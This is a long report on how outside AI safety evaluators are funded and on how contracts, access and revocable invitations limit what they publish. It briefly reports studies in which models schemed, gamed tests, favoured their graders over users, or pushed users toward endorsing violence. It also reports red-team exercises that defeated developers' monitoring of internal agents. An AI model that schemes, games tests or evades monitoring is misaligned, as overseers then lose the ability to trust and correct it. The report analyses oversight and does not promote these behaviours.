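Rejected proposals would be the most useful evidence. Suppose Coefficient or DSIT published the subject of every application, with the names removed. If a fifth of the applicants had proposed tests for harm to mental health and almost none were funded, payers would be the main obstacle. If hardly anyone had proposed such tests, the explanation would more likely be evaluators' interests or the difficulty of the work, though some people may not apply to a funder that has already announced other priorities.

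As an experiment, a funder could also offer $5 million for outside tests of emotional reliance on chatbots and see who applied. Applications from established evaluators would suggest that they had been neglecting the subject for lack of money. If only newcomers applied, the established groups' missions would seem a more important reason than money. If good applicants were funded but couldn't produce a convincing test, the problem would be that the subject is hard to test.

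The AI Office's demand for manipulation tests already resembles this experiment, with mixed results. FAR.AI had tested Google's Gemini for manipulation before it received the Founders Pledge grant, so its interest didn't begin with that money. Apart organised a six-month task force around the AI Office's August 2026 deadline. The AI Office's needs seem to have influenced Apart's choice of subject more than they influenced FAR.AI's, though Apart may have wanted to do the work anyway.

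Evaluators could publish what they spend on each risk, listing general support and restricted money separately. Outsiders could then compare the two to see how far the restrictions had changed an organisation's work. If it spent both in the same way, it would probably have chosen the same topics without the restrictions.

### Tests that no customer requested

FAR.AI's test of Gemini shows what an evaluator can do without a customer commissioning the work. Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence, but it would try to persuade a user to endorse it. Founders Pledge reports that after FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The report mentions no customer for the original test, and FAR.AI gets most of its money from donations and grants, so general support probably paid for it.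 In this case, an outside evaluator seems to have influenced what a developer tested.

In December 2024, Apollo similarly published a study of scheming in six frontier models. Several were capable of it when Apollo strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Open Philanthropy's general support for Apollo could pay for this kind of research. The example isn't perfect, because Apollo's assessment of o1 for OpenAI came out on the same day, but a developer wouldn't normally commission a comparison that included its competitors' models.

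METR's research on whether AI speeds up programmers had no paying customer. Commissioned work can support research that nobody ordered. Epoch AI, for example, reinvests any profit from its partnerships, mainly by subsidising its public research.

General support seems to free evaluators from customers more than from donors' concerns. Apollo and METR used their freedom to study scheming and the pace of AI progress, subjects that already interested their funders. An evaluator would be allowed to spend a large general grant on eating disorders, but it might worry that the donor wouldn't renew the grant.

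### Which risks have little outside money?

Harm to children and to mental health is the clearest gap, though not because experts think it unimportant. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes addiction to AI and help with self-harm in one of the four categories of risk that it says audits should cover. Staff from METR, Apollo, Transluce and Epoch AI contributed to the paper, though they didn't necessarily endorse every claim. Transluce, at least, has asked donors to pay for work on mental health and child safety.

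Governments study parts of the problem themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and noted early signs of emotional impact on users. Such research can show how common a harm might be, but an outside evaluator would still need to test how each new model responds to a vulnerable person.

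Developers have test data that outside evaluators can't easily get, even with more money. OpenAI derives many of its hardest under-18 tests from real use of its products, and an outsider can't obtain those conversations without its help. An evaluator could write its own examples or recruit volunteers, but it might miss gradual changes that appear over weeks of private chats. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in all six under-18 categories. An embedded evaluator could check that claim against the original examples, with suitable privacy protections, if somebody paid for the work and OpenAI agreed.

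Testing for broader social effects, such as bias, loss of privacy and environmental damage, depends partly on what developers disclose. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports by developers and 248 evaluations by outside researchers, so outsiders evidently do study these subjects. But only developers can give authoritative figures for some of them, such as a model's running costs or the labour behind content moderation. According to interviews for the study, developers give these disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement. More grants for outsiders would therefore be of limited use unless developers had a duty to disclose. One lot of the European tender covers sociotechnical risks. It could pay for some of the testing but won't by itself produce the missing records.

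Interactions between AI agents may be the most neglected risk. At a 2026 policy event, Patricia Paskov of RAND argued that existing frameworks, including the developers' own policies and the EU's AI Act, assess one model at a time, even though agents that are safe individually can cause harm together (*Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026)). She cited AISI research on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools. The share of these tools that let an agent take action, rather than only look up information, rose from 24% to 65% between late 2024 and early 2026.

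Paskov is developing tests of how agents influence one another, but no developer is an obvious buyer. If an OpenAI agent and a Google agent caused harm only when they interacted, each company could reasonably say that its own model had passed. Neither would have much reason to pay for a test of both, or to let the other's evaluator examine an unreleased model. A foundation or a government would be a more likely customer.

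## Can an evaluator publish findings a developer dislikes?

An evaluator that chooses its own subject and finds funding may still need a developer's permission to publish its findings. If it studies an unreleased model or the company's internal records, its right to publish depends on the contract it signed to get access.

### OpenAI's standard contracts

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators in November 2025. The contracts let an evaluator use its results in research and academic publications, but it must first submit the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". The excerpts don't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing or set a deadline for its answer. In the accompanying post, OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is a much narrower power. If OpenAI rejected a report for being too harsh, the evaluator could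 cite the post, but the contract might not help it.

The excerpts also treat the outputs of any "non-public model" as OpenAI's confidential information, along with anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using one. A model is non-public if the public doesn't have access to it on the date the evaluator proposes to publish, so a launch can lift the restriction on some results. But the definition covers individual versions and snapshots. If an evaluator caught an early checkpoint deceiving its testers, and OpenAI trained the behaviour away before launch, the evaluator would still need permission to describe the deception, because the public never had access to that checkpoint. The same seems to be true of the versions with fewer safeguards that OpenAI supplies for tests of dangerous abilities.

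The clause that keeps fees secret also covers every other term, so an evaluator can't tell readers what it agreed to without OpenAI's consent. Readers of a mild report therefore can't tell whether OpenAI could have blocked a harsher one. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the contract excerpts, but it calls them illustrative, and individual contracts may differ.

One excerpt is less restrictive. It refers to a "Researcher" where the others refer to a "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different kind of agreement. It lifts confidentiality from noncommercial research on a version that OpenAI has made generally available, even if OpenAI hasn't approved the publication. Confidentiality for other information ends two years after OpenAI shared it, unless it is a trade secret. Two years is a long time in this field, and a researcher who learned something about o3 in April 2025 would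 have to wait until April 2027 to publish it. The excerpt also allows disclosures that a law or court requires, if the researcher tries to limit them. A legal duty to report to the government, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would fit that exception.

Even the stricter terms are better than METR's early ones. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its first work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements, with no "right or responsibility to disclose" its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform decisions about release. METR never had the final version of GPT-4, and it could not fine-tune (further train) the versions it did have, though doing so might have revealed more dangerous abilities. It therefore asked people not to say that it had audited either model. This correction was useful because readers who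 saw the outside tests mentioned in GPT-4's system card could easily have taken them for an endorsement.

### Publication terms in the embedded pilots

For its embedded pilots, OpenAI agreed to narrower controls with at least two of the four evaluators, Apollo and Transluce. Their contracts give OpenAI a redaction right, which lets it have material removed from their reports before publication.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, and the other on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect such behaviour. According to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions and how far readers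 can check them.

For example, Apollo might conclude that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, and support this with details of how OpenAI scored the model's answers. OpenAI could probably have the details removed as confidential. Readers would still get the conclusion, with a note that they couldn't see the evidence, so they would know why they had to trust Apollo.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as the system's logs. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from a report based on gossip, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish facts that only its employees know. If OpenAI declines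 to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

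The harsher restriction on Transluce concerns models that OpenAI uses internally but has not released. Transluce will have access to at least one, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models. If it found that one of them routinely deceived the people checking its work, it would have to leave that out of its public report. This is a serious gap, because a model with access to OpenAI's own systems can do harm even if no one outside the company uses it.

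Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee is a better audience than the team whose work Transluce is assessing. Transluce describes it as independent, but it belongs to a foundation that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and it need not tell the public what it learns.

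METR has shown that evaluators can report publicly on internal models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer. The developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Combining several developers in one report may make them more willing to share, since no company has to face bad publicity alone. But readers may then find it harder to tell which company has which problem.

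In its pilot at OpenAI, METR can sample saved versions of a model from one large training run and examine the monitoring records. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the public can learn very little from a lack of bad news from it. OpenAI lists disclosure periods among its protocols for the pilots. Such periods normally give a company time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. A few weeks' delay is sensible for a report of a security hole, but a finding about whether a model is safe to release loses much of its value if it is published after the release.

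### Limiting a report by limiting access

OpenAI can avoid an unwelcome finding without redacting anything if the evaluator never sees the evidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might see staff disagreeing about a risk. OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo can talk to freely. If anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

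OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Limits on access also have a legitimate purpose, because visitors who could read all of a company's messages might see customers' data, personnel disputes and plans useful to competitors. But OpenAI promised "employee-like access", and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable.

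In December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot to part of one model's training. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

The dispute matters because Apollo is supposed to check four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone reading their reasoning would detect it. Access to part of one model's training would help Apollo check the first claim but would give almost no evidence of how models behave in daily use at OpenAI. Apollo might then truthfully report that it had found no subversion, and a careless reader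 could take this as support for all four.

Before the pilot began, Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore the findings when making decisions. Apollo still accepted a pilot that it considered inadequate. That can be a good choice if Apollo explains the shortcomings, which it has done, and if the first visit leads to a better second one. The danger is that OpenAI gets credit for having outside assessors even if they can't assess much.

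Mowshowitz reports that some of OpenAI's former safety researchers find the pilots' conditions unacceptable. Tomek Korbak's objection to hiring auditors for a specific job applies here too. Mowshowitz himself welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but he agrees that they don't fulfil Altman's promise.

### Unfavourable findings that evaluators did publish

Despite these controls, evaluators have published a fair number of results that developers probably didn't enjoy. The table lists some of the clearest.

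| Finding | Access it needed | Money behind the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, December 2024: several frontier models could scheme when strongly nudged towards a goal | Six models, most of them already public | Mostly grants |
| METR, 2025: OpenAI gave it little time to test o3, which tended to game the tests | Early access to o3 | Donations, plus free model use |
| Epoch AI, April 2025: o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath, after OpenAI had announced about 25% | The released model | Mostly grants, though OpenAI had paid for the benchmark |
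| Apollo and OpenAI, September 2025: frontier models showed behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests | A joint project with OpenAI | Mostly grants |
| FAR.AI: Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence | Probably only a public model | Mostly donations and grants |
| METR, 2026: one researcher defeated Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents with modest effort | Three weeks inside Anthropic | Donations |
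| METR and Redwood Research, October 2026: OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had new vulnerabilities | Three weeks inside OpenAI | Donations and grants |

METR's complaint about OpenAI's o3 is an example of an evaluator criticising the conditions of its own work. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's concern that it had less time to test o3 than earlier models, and its view that testing before release is not enough to manage the risks. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

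OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) is unusual because OpenAI published the bad news itself. It also announced an early method for reducing the behaviour, which must have made the finding easier to accept. Later joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI is harder to see as good publicity. Apollo reports that, as one kind of training progressed, they found models increasingly favouring the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions, or even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

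The last finding in the table comes from *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). Rein and Kaufman had access to internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen of OpenAI's technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report and published an account about ten weeks after the exercise ended.

None of the seven findings came from an evaluator funded mainly by developers' fees. The table is weak evidence that fees keep evaluators quiet, though, because the evaluators also study different subjects. Donor-funded groups tend to study misbehaviour and weak oversight, where a bad result embarrasses the developer. Irregular, which developers pay, mostly measures how well models can hack. It published the large improvement in GPT-6 Astra's hacking although OpenAI is a client. That result is alarming, but it also makes the model look very capable,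 as Leicht's argument about capability findings would predict, so it is a poor test of whether Irregular could publish something OpenAI hated.

Publishing unfavorable findings doesn't seem to have ruined any evaluator's relations with developers. In its *18 Month Update* (2024), published eight days after its study of scheming, Apollo Research reported that it had expanded its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and started working with Amazon and Microsoft. At the time it was still looking for long-term donors who would give at least $1 million, so it still had reason to care what others thought of it.

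### The findings nobody sees

The table lists only published findings, so it can't show how many others developers or the evaluators themselves kept from the public. Its seven unfavourable conclusions could be all that evaluators reached, or only a quarter of 28.

Contracts make it harder to find out whether evaluators can publish findings a developer dislikes. An evaluator that needs written approval normally can't publish a finding without it, and if the contract's terms are confidential, it may not be able to explain why. A confidentiality clause kept OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath from the public for weeks.

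A developer's system card may omit an outside evaluator's findings. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant, so a result could be missing because the test failed for technical reasons, because it duplicated another test, or because OpenAI disliked the result.

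An evaluator can also soften its findings before anyone asks for a redaction. If it expects a long argument over the sentence "the safeguards do not work", it might submit "the safeguards have room for improvement" instead. The developer would then approve the report unchanged, and both sides could truthfully deny censorship.

A shorter public version doesn't prove that findings were suppressed. METR and Redwood had a good reason to keep their full report inside OpenAI, because a detailed guide to a monitoring system's weaknesses would help people evade it, and perhaps also a future model trained on the report.

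The pilots should produce slightly better evidence because OpenAI and the evaluators announced them in advance. Apollo has promised two reports on named subjects, so if only one appears, readers will know to ask about the other. Nobody had promised reports from METR's first pilots, so the public would not have known if one was missing.

### Payment, contracts and the next invitation

An evaluator might withhold findings because the developer can stop paying it, use the contract to block publication, or decline to invite it back. Removing one of these pressures may leave the others in place, though people often discuss all three as a single problem of "independence".

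METR received computing credits for its early research but no fee, and its contract still prevented it from publishing its conclusions. OpenAI had been an important customer of Epoch AI, but Epoch AI could publish a disappointing score for o3 because the model had been released and anyone could use it. Epoch AI published the score even though it had reason to worry about future work from OpenAI, which is modest evidence that past payment doesn't necessarily stop an evaluator from publishing unfavorable findings.

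The wish to be invited back is the hardest pressure to remove, because an evaluator feels it even when it takes no money from the developer and has signed a contract with generous terms. Losing access can also cost more than losing a fee. In the earlier example, a harsh report made renewal 30 percentage points less likely, for an expected loss of $45,000 in fees. Suppose a charity that evaluates AI raises $10 million a year, and its donors would give 10% less if a major developer shut it out. If a harsh report made that 30 percentage points more likely, the expected loss would be $300,000 a year, even if the charity had never taken money from the developer.

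The numbers are invented, and donations could rise instead, because donors who worry about AI might give more to a charity that lost access for publishing accurate findings. Its staff would still lose the chance to study the newest models, which is the main reason many of them took the job.

An evaluator can avoid the pressure from being paid by refusing fees, and the pressure from contractual control by securing a firm right to publish. It can avoid both by testing only released models with its own money, as FAR.AI seems to have done with Gemini, but then it would learn nothing about a model before launch or about how the developer uses AI internally. As long as developers choose whether to grant access, an evaluator that wants to know those things has to care whether the developer will invite it back.

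### Does revocable access defeat METR's independence?

SE Gyges, a writer on AI, argued in September 2026 that METR isn't independent of a developer that can withdraw METR's access at any time, however carefully it chooses its donors. This goes further than the complaints about shared funders and friendships, because it would still apply if all of METR's money came from people with no connection to AI.

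The argument is strongest for METR's most distinctive work. Another group could repeat METR's tests of a public model and expose a lenient result, but almost nobody could repeat its three weeks inside OpenAI. Readers have to rely more on METR's judgement when others can't check its work, which is also when METR depends most on the company's goodwill.

The best evidence that developers don't punish METR for unwelcome findings is that they kept working with it after it criticised them. METR complained about how little time it had to test o3, and OpenAI let it test GPT-5 a few months later. It reported that one researcher could defeat Anthropic's monitoring, and in October Anthropic began to give it embedded access. It published the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and on 16 November OpenAI announced plans for two more METR assessments, one of them another test of monitoring.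 NPR also says a recent METR report on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's model development raised concern about AI systems that build their successors.

Developers may have good reasons not to drop an evaluator over critical findings. A developer that dropped METR after a critical report would face questions from journalists and legislators, and its competitors could advertise that they still work with METR. METR also works with several developers, so no single one could end its research by denying it access. These protections depend on publicity, because a developer can quietly stop inviting an evaluator if nobody knows about their disagreement. This makes the right to describe a refusal valuable.

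Still, the examples don't fully answer Gyges. Holes in a monitoring system are problems a developer can fix and its own safety staff probably want to hear about. OpenAI was already changing its system when METR and Redwood tested it, and Rein and Kaufman did not assess the changes. A much harder test would be a finding that a nearly finished model was too dangerous to release. Such a finding could cost the developer billions of dollars, and METR's past experience is weak evidence of how a company would react.

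"Defeats" therefore seems too strong. Revocable access gives developers influence over METR, so readers should trust its private assessments somewhat less. But METR has used its access to publish things that an outsider couldn't have discovered. Without that access, it would have been more independent but much less informative. Gyges's argument supports giving evaluators a legal right of access more than it supports ignoring what METR publishes.

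### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators working inside a developer also need its employees to feel free to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

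The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear policy violations, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. On 9 October it accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

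In an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October, the researchers denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for a different reason, accusing her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the email for recruiting and never completed her request to remove it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

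These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak may have been the right person to talk to METR and still have shared something that OpenAI hadn't cleared, or OpenAI may have applied a vague rule harshly to someone it had stopped trusting. Outsiders could judge better if OpenAI published an explanation of which rule each researcher broke, though it may have legal and privacy reasons not to.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make evaluations worse. An employee who helps an outside evaluator has to decide many times a day whether a document or a remark is within the agreed limits. If a wrong decision could end their career, it is safest to volunteer nothing. The evaluator might then be free to publish but miss the most important problem because no one mentioned it.

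A list of pre-approved contacts may help here, since employees on it at least know that OpenAI has authorised the conversation. But the same system discourages employees who aren't on the list from raising concerns, because the assessor has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss a concern properly.

In their letter, the researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI has kept working with METR, but the access it announced in November is well short of what Altman had promised two months earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals contributed to the shortfall.

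## How easily could these organisations run out of money?

At the end of 2024, METR had enough in reserve to run for about eight months without any income, and FAR.AI had enough for at least ten. Few organisations lose all their income at once. They are more likely to lose their largest funder, which is especially dangerous for an evaluator that gets most of its money from one foundation.

### Calculating runway and concentration

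Runway is the number of months an organisation can operate before its reserves run out:

runway = reserves ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

The formula works only when spending exceeds income. For an organisation that breaks even or runs a surplus, it is more useful to divide reserves by monthly spending, which shows how many months it could last with no income.

Funder concentration is the degree to which income comes from a few sources. A simple way to measure it is to square each source's share of income and add up the results:

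concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

An evaluator with one funder scores 1, and an evaluator with ten equal funders scores 0.1.

Suppose an evaluator has 30 staff, who each cost $200,000 a year including overheads. It also has $3 million a year in other expenses, so it spends $9 million a year, or $750,000 a month. Its income is $8.4 million a year, and it has $4.5 million in reserve.

| Source | Income a year | Share |
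|---|---|---|
| Largest foundation | $4,200,000 | 50% |
| Second foundation | $2,100,000 | 25% |
| Developer contract | $840,000 | 10% |
| Government contract | $840,000 | 10% |
| Small donations | $420,000 | 5% |

If the small donations count as one source, the organisation's funding concentration (the sum of each source's squared share) is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.335, about the same as if it had three equal funders. It also gets free model use that would otherwise cost $1.2 million a year.

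The next table shows what happens if it loses its largest funder, then its free model use and then the developer contract. The losses are cumulative, and all of them happen before it has spent any of its reserves.

| Situation | Monthly spending | Monthly income | Runway | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No losses | $750,000 | $700,000 | 90 months | 0.34 |
| Largest foundation stops giving | $750,000 | $350,000 | 11 months | 0.34 |
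| Free model use ends too | $850,000 | $350,000 | 9 months | 0.34 |
| Developer contract ends too | $850,000 | $280,000 | 8 months | 0.47 |

The first loss, when the largest foundation leaves, does most of the financial damage. Yet funding concentration hardly changes, because the second foundation now provides half of a much smaller income. Concentration is therefore useful as a warning before a loss but is a poor guide to how much harm the loss has done.

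The developer has less power than the main donor to close this evaluator. But if the developer ended both the contract and the free model use while the foundations kept giving, the evaluator's runway would fall from 90 months to 20. Without free use, the evaluator could protect its reserves by running fewer tests, but this would limit its work.

Pay is most of the evaluator's budget, but closing the gap left by the largest foundation through staff cuts alone would mean dismissing 24 of its 30 people. Dismissing 15 immediately would extend the runway from 11 months to 30, ignoring severance pay. If the evaluator waited three months, hoping for another donor, the same cuts would give it only 22 months from then. An evaluator that has just lost a funder therefore has a strong reason to cut staff quickly, even though the people it dismisses may be the ones who could win new grants.

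### The accounts of three evaluators

METR, FAR.AI and Transluce all file public tax returns. The figures below for METR come from ProPublica, and those for the other two come from Siviq, a website that displays US nonprofit filings. In the table, "reserves" means net assets, or everything the charity owns minus what it owes.

| Evaluator | Period | Income | Spending | Reserves at the end | Months of spending covered |
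|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2024 | $13.6 million | $8.2 million | $5.4 million | 8 |
| FAR.AI | 2024 | $24.3 million | $8.6 million | $22.5 million | 31, or 11 without restricted money |
| Transluce | 29 May to 31 December 2024 | $6.9 million | $1.7 million | $5.2 million | 22 |

All three took in more than they spent, so none was running down its reserves. METR's reserves exactly equal its surplus for the year, so it started 2024 with nothing saved on its own books. Its usual costs were probably a little higher than the table shows, because six of its staff also received a total of about $458,000 from a related organisation. METR's position has improved a great deal since then. The $71 million in commitments it reported in 2026 would cover more than eight years of spending at its 2024 rate, though it has grown and may not receive all the money at once.

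Restricted grants make it hard to judge how long an organisation's money would last. According to its accounts, FAR.AI had $22.5 million in reserves, of which $14.8 million was restricted. The remaining $7.7 million would have covered all its spending for about 11 months. This estimate is cautious because the restricted money would also have covered some of that spending.

FAR.AI could also have cut a lot of its spending before having to stop testing models. In 2024 it spent only about $3 million on technical research. It also spent nearly $2 million on events, $1.5 million on grants to other researchers and $1.1 million on a shared office for people working on AI safety. If it had kept only research and administration, its unrestricted money would have lasted about 23 months.

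FAR.AI earned $429,091 from services in 2024, less than 2% of its income and less than the $610,046 it made from investments. Even if all of that service income came from developers, FAR.AI was far below its own 10% limit and could have lost every developer client without much financial trouble.

Transluce had the longest runway when restricted money is excluded, but it was new, with seven employees in its first filing. According to Siviq, it had already signed a lease committing it to about $1.1 million of future rent, a cost it could not cut simply by dismissing people. Transluce later sought to raise $11 million in one year. If it spent at that rate, the $5.2 million it held at the end of 2024 would last less than six months. A growing evaluator can therefore raise more money every year and still have a shorter runway.

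Outsiders usually can't calculate funder concentration from these filings because the public copies leave out donors' names, though donors' own filings reveal some of them. Grantable, a website that compiles grants from tax filings, lists four grants to FAR.AI under 2025, totalling $15.4 million. National Philanthropic Trust gave $14.4 million of that, which makes the concentration 0.88. But the trust manages donor-advised funds, accounts from which individual donors recommend grants. FAR.AI depends heavily on one person if all the trust's money came from a single donor, but its concentration would be only about 0.05 if the money came equally from 20 donors.

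Epoch AI depends much more clearly on one funder. Coefficient has provided about $47.8 million of the $50 million in large donations whose amounts Epoch AI discloses, a concentration of about 0.91 before counting small gifts and commercial work. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, Coefficient's two latest grants for general support came 18 months apart, and most of the money in between was for a specific project. The latest grant is probably enough to keep Epoch AI running comfortably for some time, but its long-term future still depends largely on what Coefficient decides next.

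### Apollo's search for recurring money

Apollo is the best-documented case of an evaluator that had enough money to operate but was too unsure of future funding to plan. In May 2024 it had 15 full-time staff, twice as many as eight months earlier, and a policy of keeping at least six months of runway. Open Philanthropy had just recommended a $2.2 million grant to Apollo for general support. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, that grant would have covered the whole team for less than nine months.

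That uncertainty made recruiting harder, because an evaluator with eight months of funding can't honestly promise that a job will exist in a year. Apollo Research reported that it couldn't make offers to exceptional candidates quickly enough or with enough certainty, and couldn't match their salary expectations. Some of them took jobs in industry instead.

By December 2024 Apollo Research had hired five more people, all its first choices, and kept its spending within 3% of its budget. Its runway had averaged nine months since the previous update, but it was still looking for "recurring 7-figure long-term commitments" from philanthropists. It listed fundraising as the one challenge from its earlier review that it had been unable to resolve, and said the time its leaders spent fundraising had "meaningfully detracted" from technical work and management. It also wanted to pay "less uncompetitive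 salaries".

Nine months of funding is only three months more than Apollo's minimum, so its leaders could never stop raising money for long. They had no obvious waste to cut. The problem was paying a permanent staff from a handful of grants, each with its own end date.

Few evaluators publish how much of their leaders' time fundraising takes. Transluce's 2024 filing gives a rough idea, as it attributes about 14% of directors' and senior managers' pay to fundraising. FAR.AI's filing puts its fundraising costs at zero, which is hard to believe of an organisation that raised $23 million in donations and grants. The charities probably record this time differently, so the filings are a poor way to compare them.

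Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, which let it raise money from investors to build its products. The change did not bring the recurring income it had wanted, and it still needed donors for its governance work and some of its research. It now also has to find customers, and probably more investors later.

There are signs that money became less of a constraint. According to an update from May 2026, Apollo Research had three people in a new San Francisco office and planned to have more than ten there by the end of the year. It was also hiring in London and about to open an office in Washington. The update doesn't mention fundraising difficulties, though both of the 2024 reviews did. However, a company trying to win customers has less reason to advertise such difficulties than a charity appealing for donations.

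Apollo seems to have replaced the problem of renewing grants with the problem of building a business. That may leave it better off if customers pay for its monitoring tools every month. If they don't, it will have larger offices to pay for and investors who expect growth, and it will still need donors for research that nobody buys.

### When a funder collapses

The clearest public example of a financial shock to an evaluator came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Earlier that year, the FTX Foundation had given $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. The staff of FTX's main grant fund resigned and said they could no longer process grants.

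ARC lost grant money it had already received from FTX. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the grant morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if the law allowed ARC to keep it. It set the money aside during the bankruptcy and had returned it by 2024, minus legal and administrative expenses.

ARC found this decision fairly easy because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. It recognised that the choice would be harder for an organisation that had already spent its grant and had poorer prospects of raising more. A small evaluator can therefore survive losing a large grant, but only in favourable circumstances.

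The invented evaluator would have found this harder. If its largest foundation collapsed and it decided to return the previous year's $4.2 million, it would have $300,000 left and a monthly gap of $400,000, so it would run out of money in about three weeks instead of 11 months.

A multi-year grant can also do damage if the donor fails. Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation promised the news organisation ProPublica $5 million over three years. ProPublica had received $1.6 million when the grant ended, and it later agreed to return that money to the group recovering funds for FTX's customers (ProPublica, 2022). It therefore lost the $1.6 million as well as the $3.4 million it was still expecting. A charity that had recorded the whole pledge as income might look well funded until the donor failed.

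Cancelled contracts are harder to trace than returned grants. OpenAI's standard terms keep contracts confidential, so an evaluator that lost one might not be free to say why. Closures are easy to miss too, because a project under a fiscal sponsor can end without ever having filed its own accounts. A struggling company may also find a buyer before it runs out of cash, and its financial trouble may then be reported only as an acquisition.

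The lack of well-known failures is therefore weak evidence that evaluators are financially secure. Most of them are also very new and have operated while donors were giving more each year. FAR.AI's income, for example, tripled between 2023 and 2024. Few have been through several years of falling donations.

### How each source of money fails

Grants usually end on a date the evaluator knows in advance, which gives it time to prepare, but its staff know the date too. If a two-year grant ends in December and the funder doesn't decide on renewal until October, some of the best researchers may have accepted other jobs by then. Even if the grant is renewed, the evaluator could be unable to do the work it promised.

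Fees depend on when developers release models. Suppose a ten-person company spends $200,000 a month and earns $2.4 million a year from 20 tests at $120,000 each, so it breaks even over the year. If developers release nothing from January through April, it needs $800,000 in reserve to cover its costs, even though it hasn't lost a customer. If several developers then want tests in the same month, it will have to turn some of them away or hire people it can't afford to keep.

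Government funding is vulnerable to the annual budget. Several of AISI's contracts ended on the same day, 31 March 2025, so an evaluator with three of them could have lost all three at once. When calculating how concentrated an evaluator's funding is, it makes more sense to count such contracts as one source than as three.

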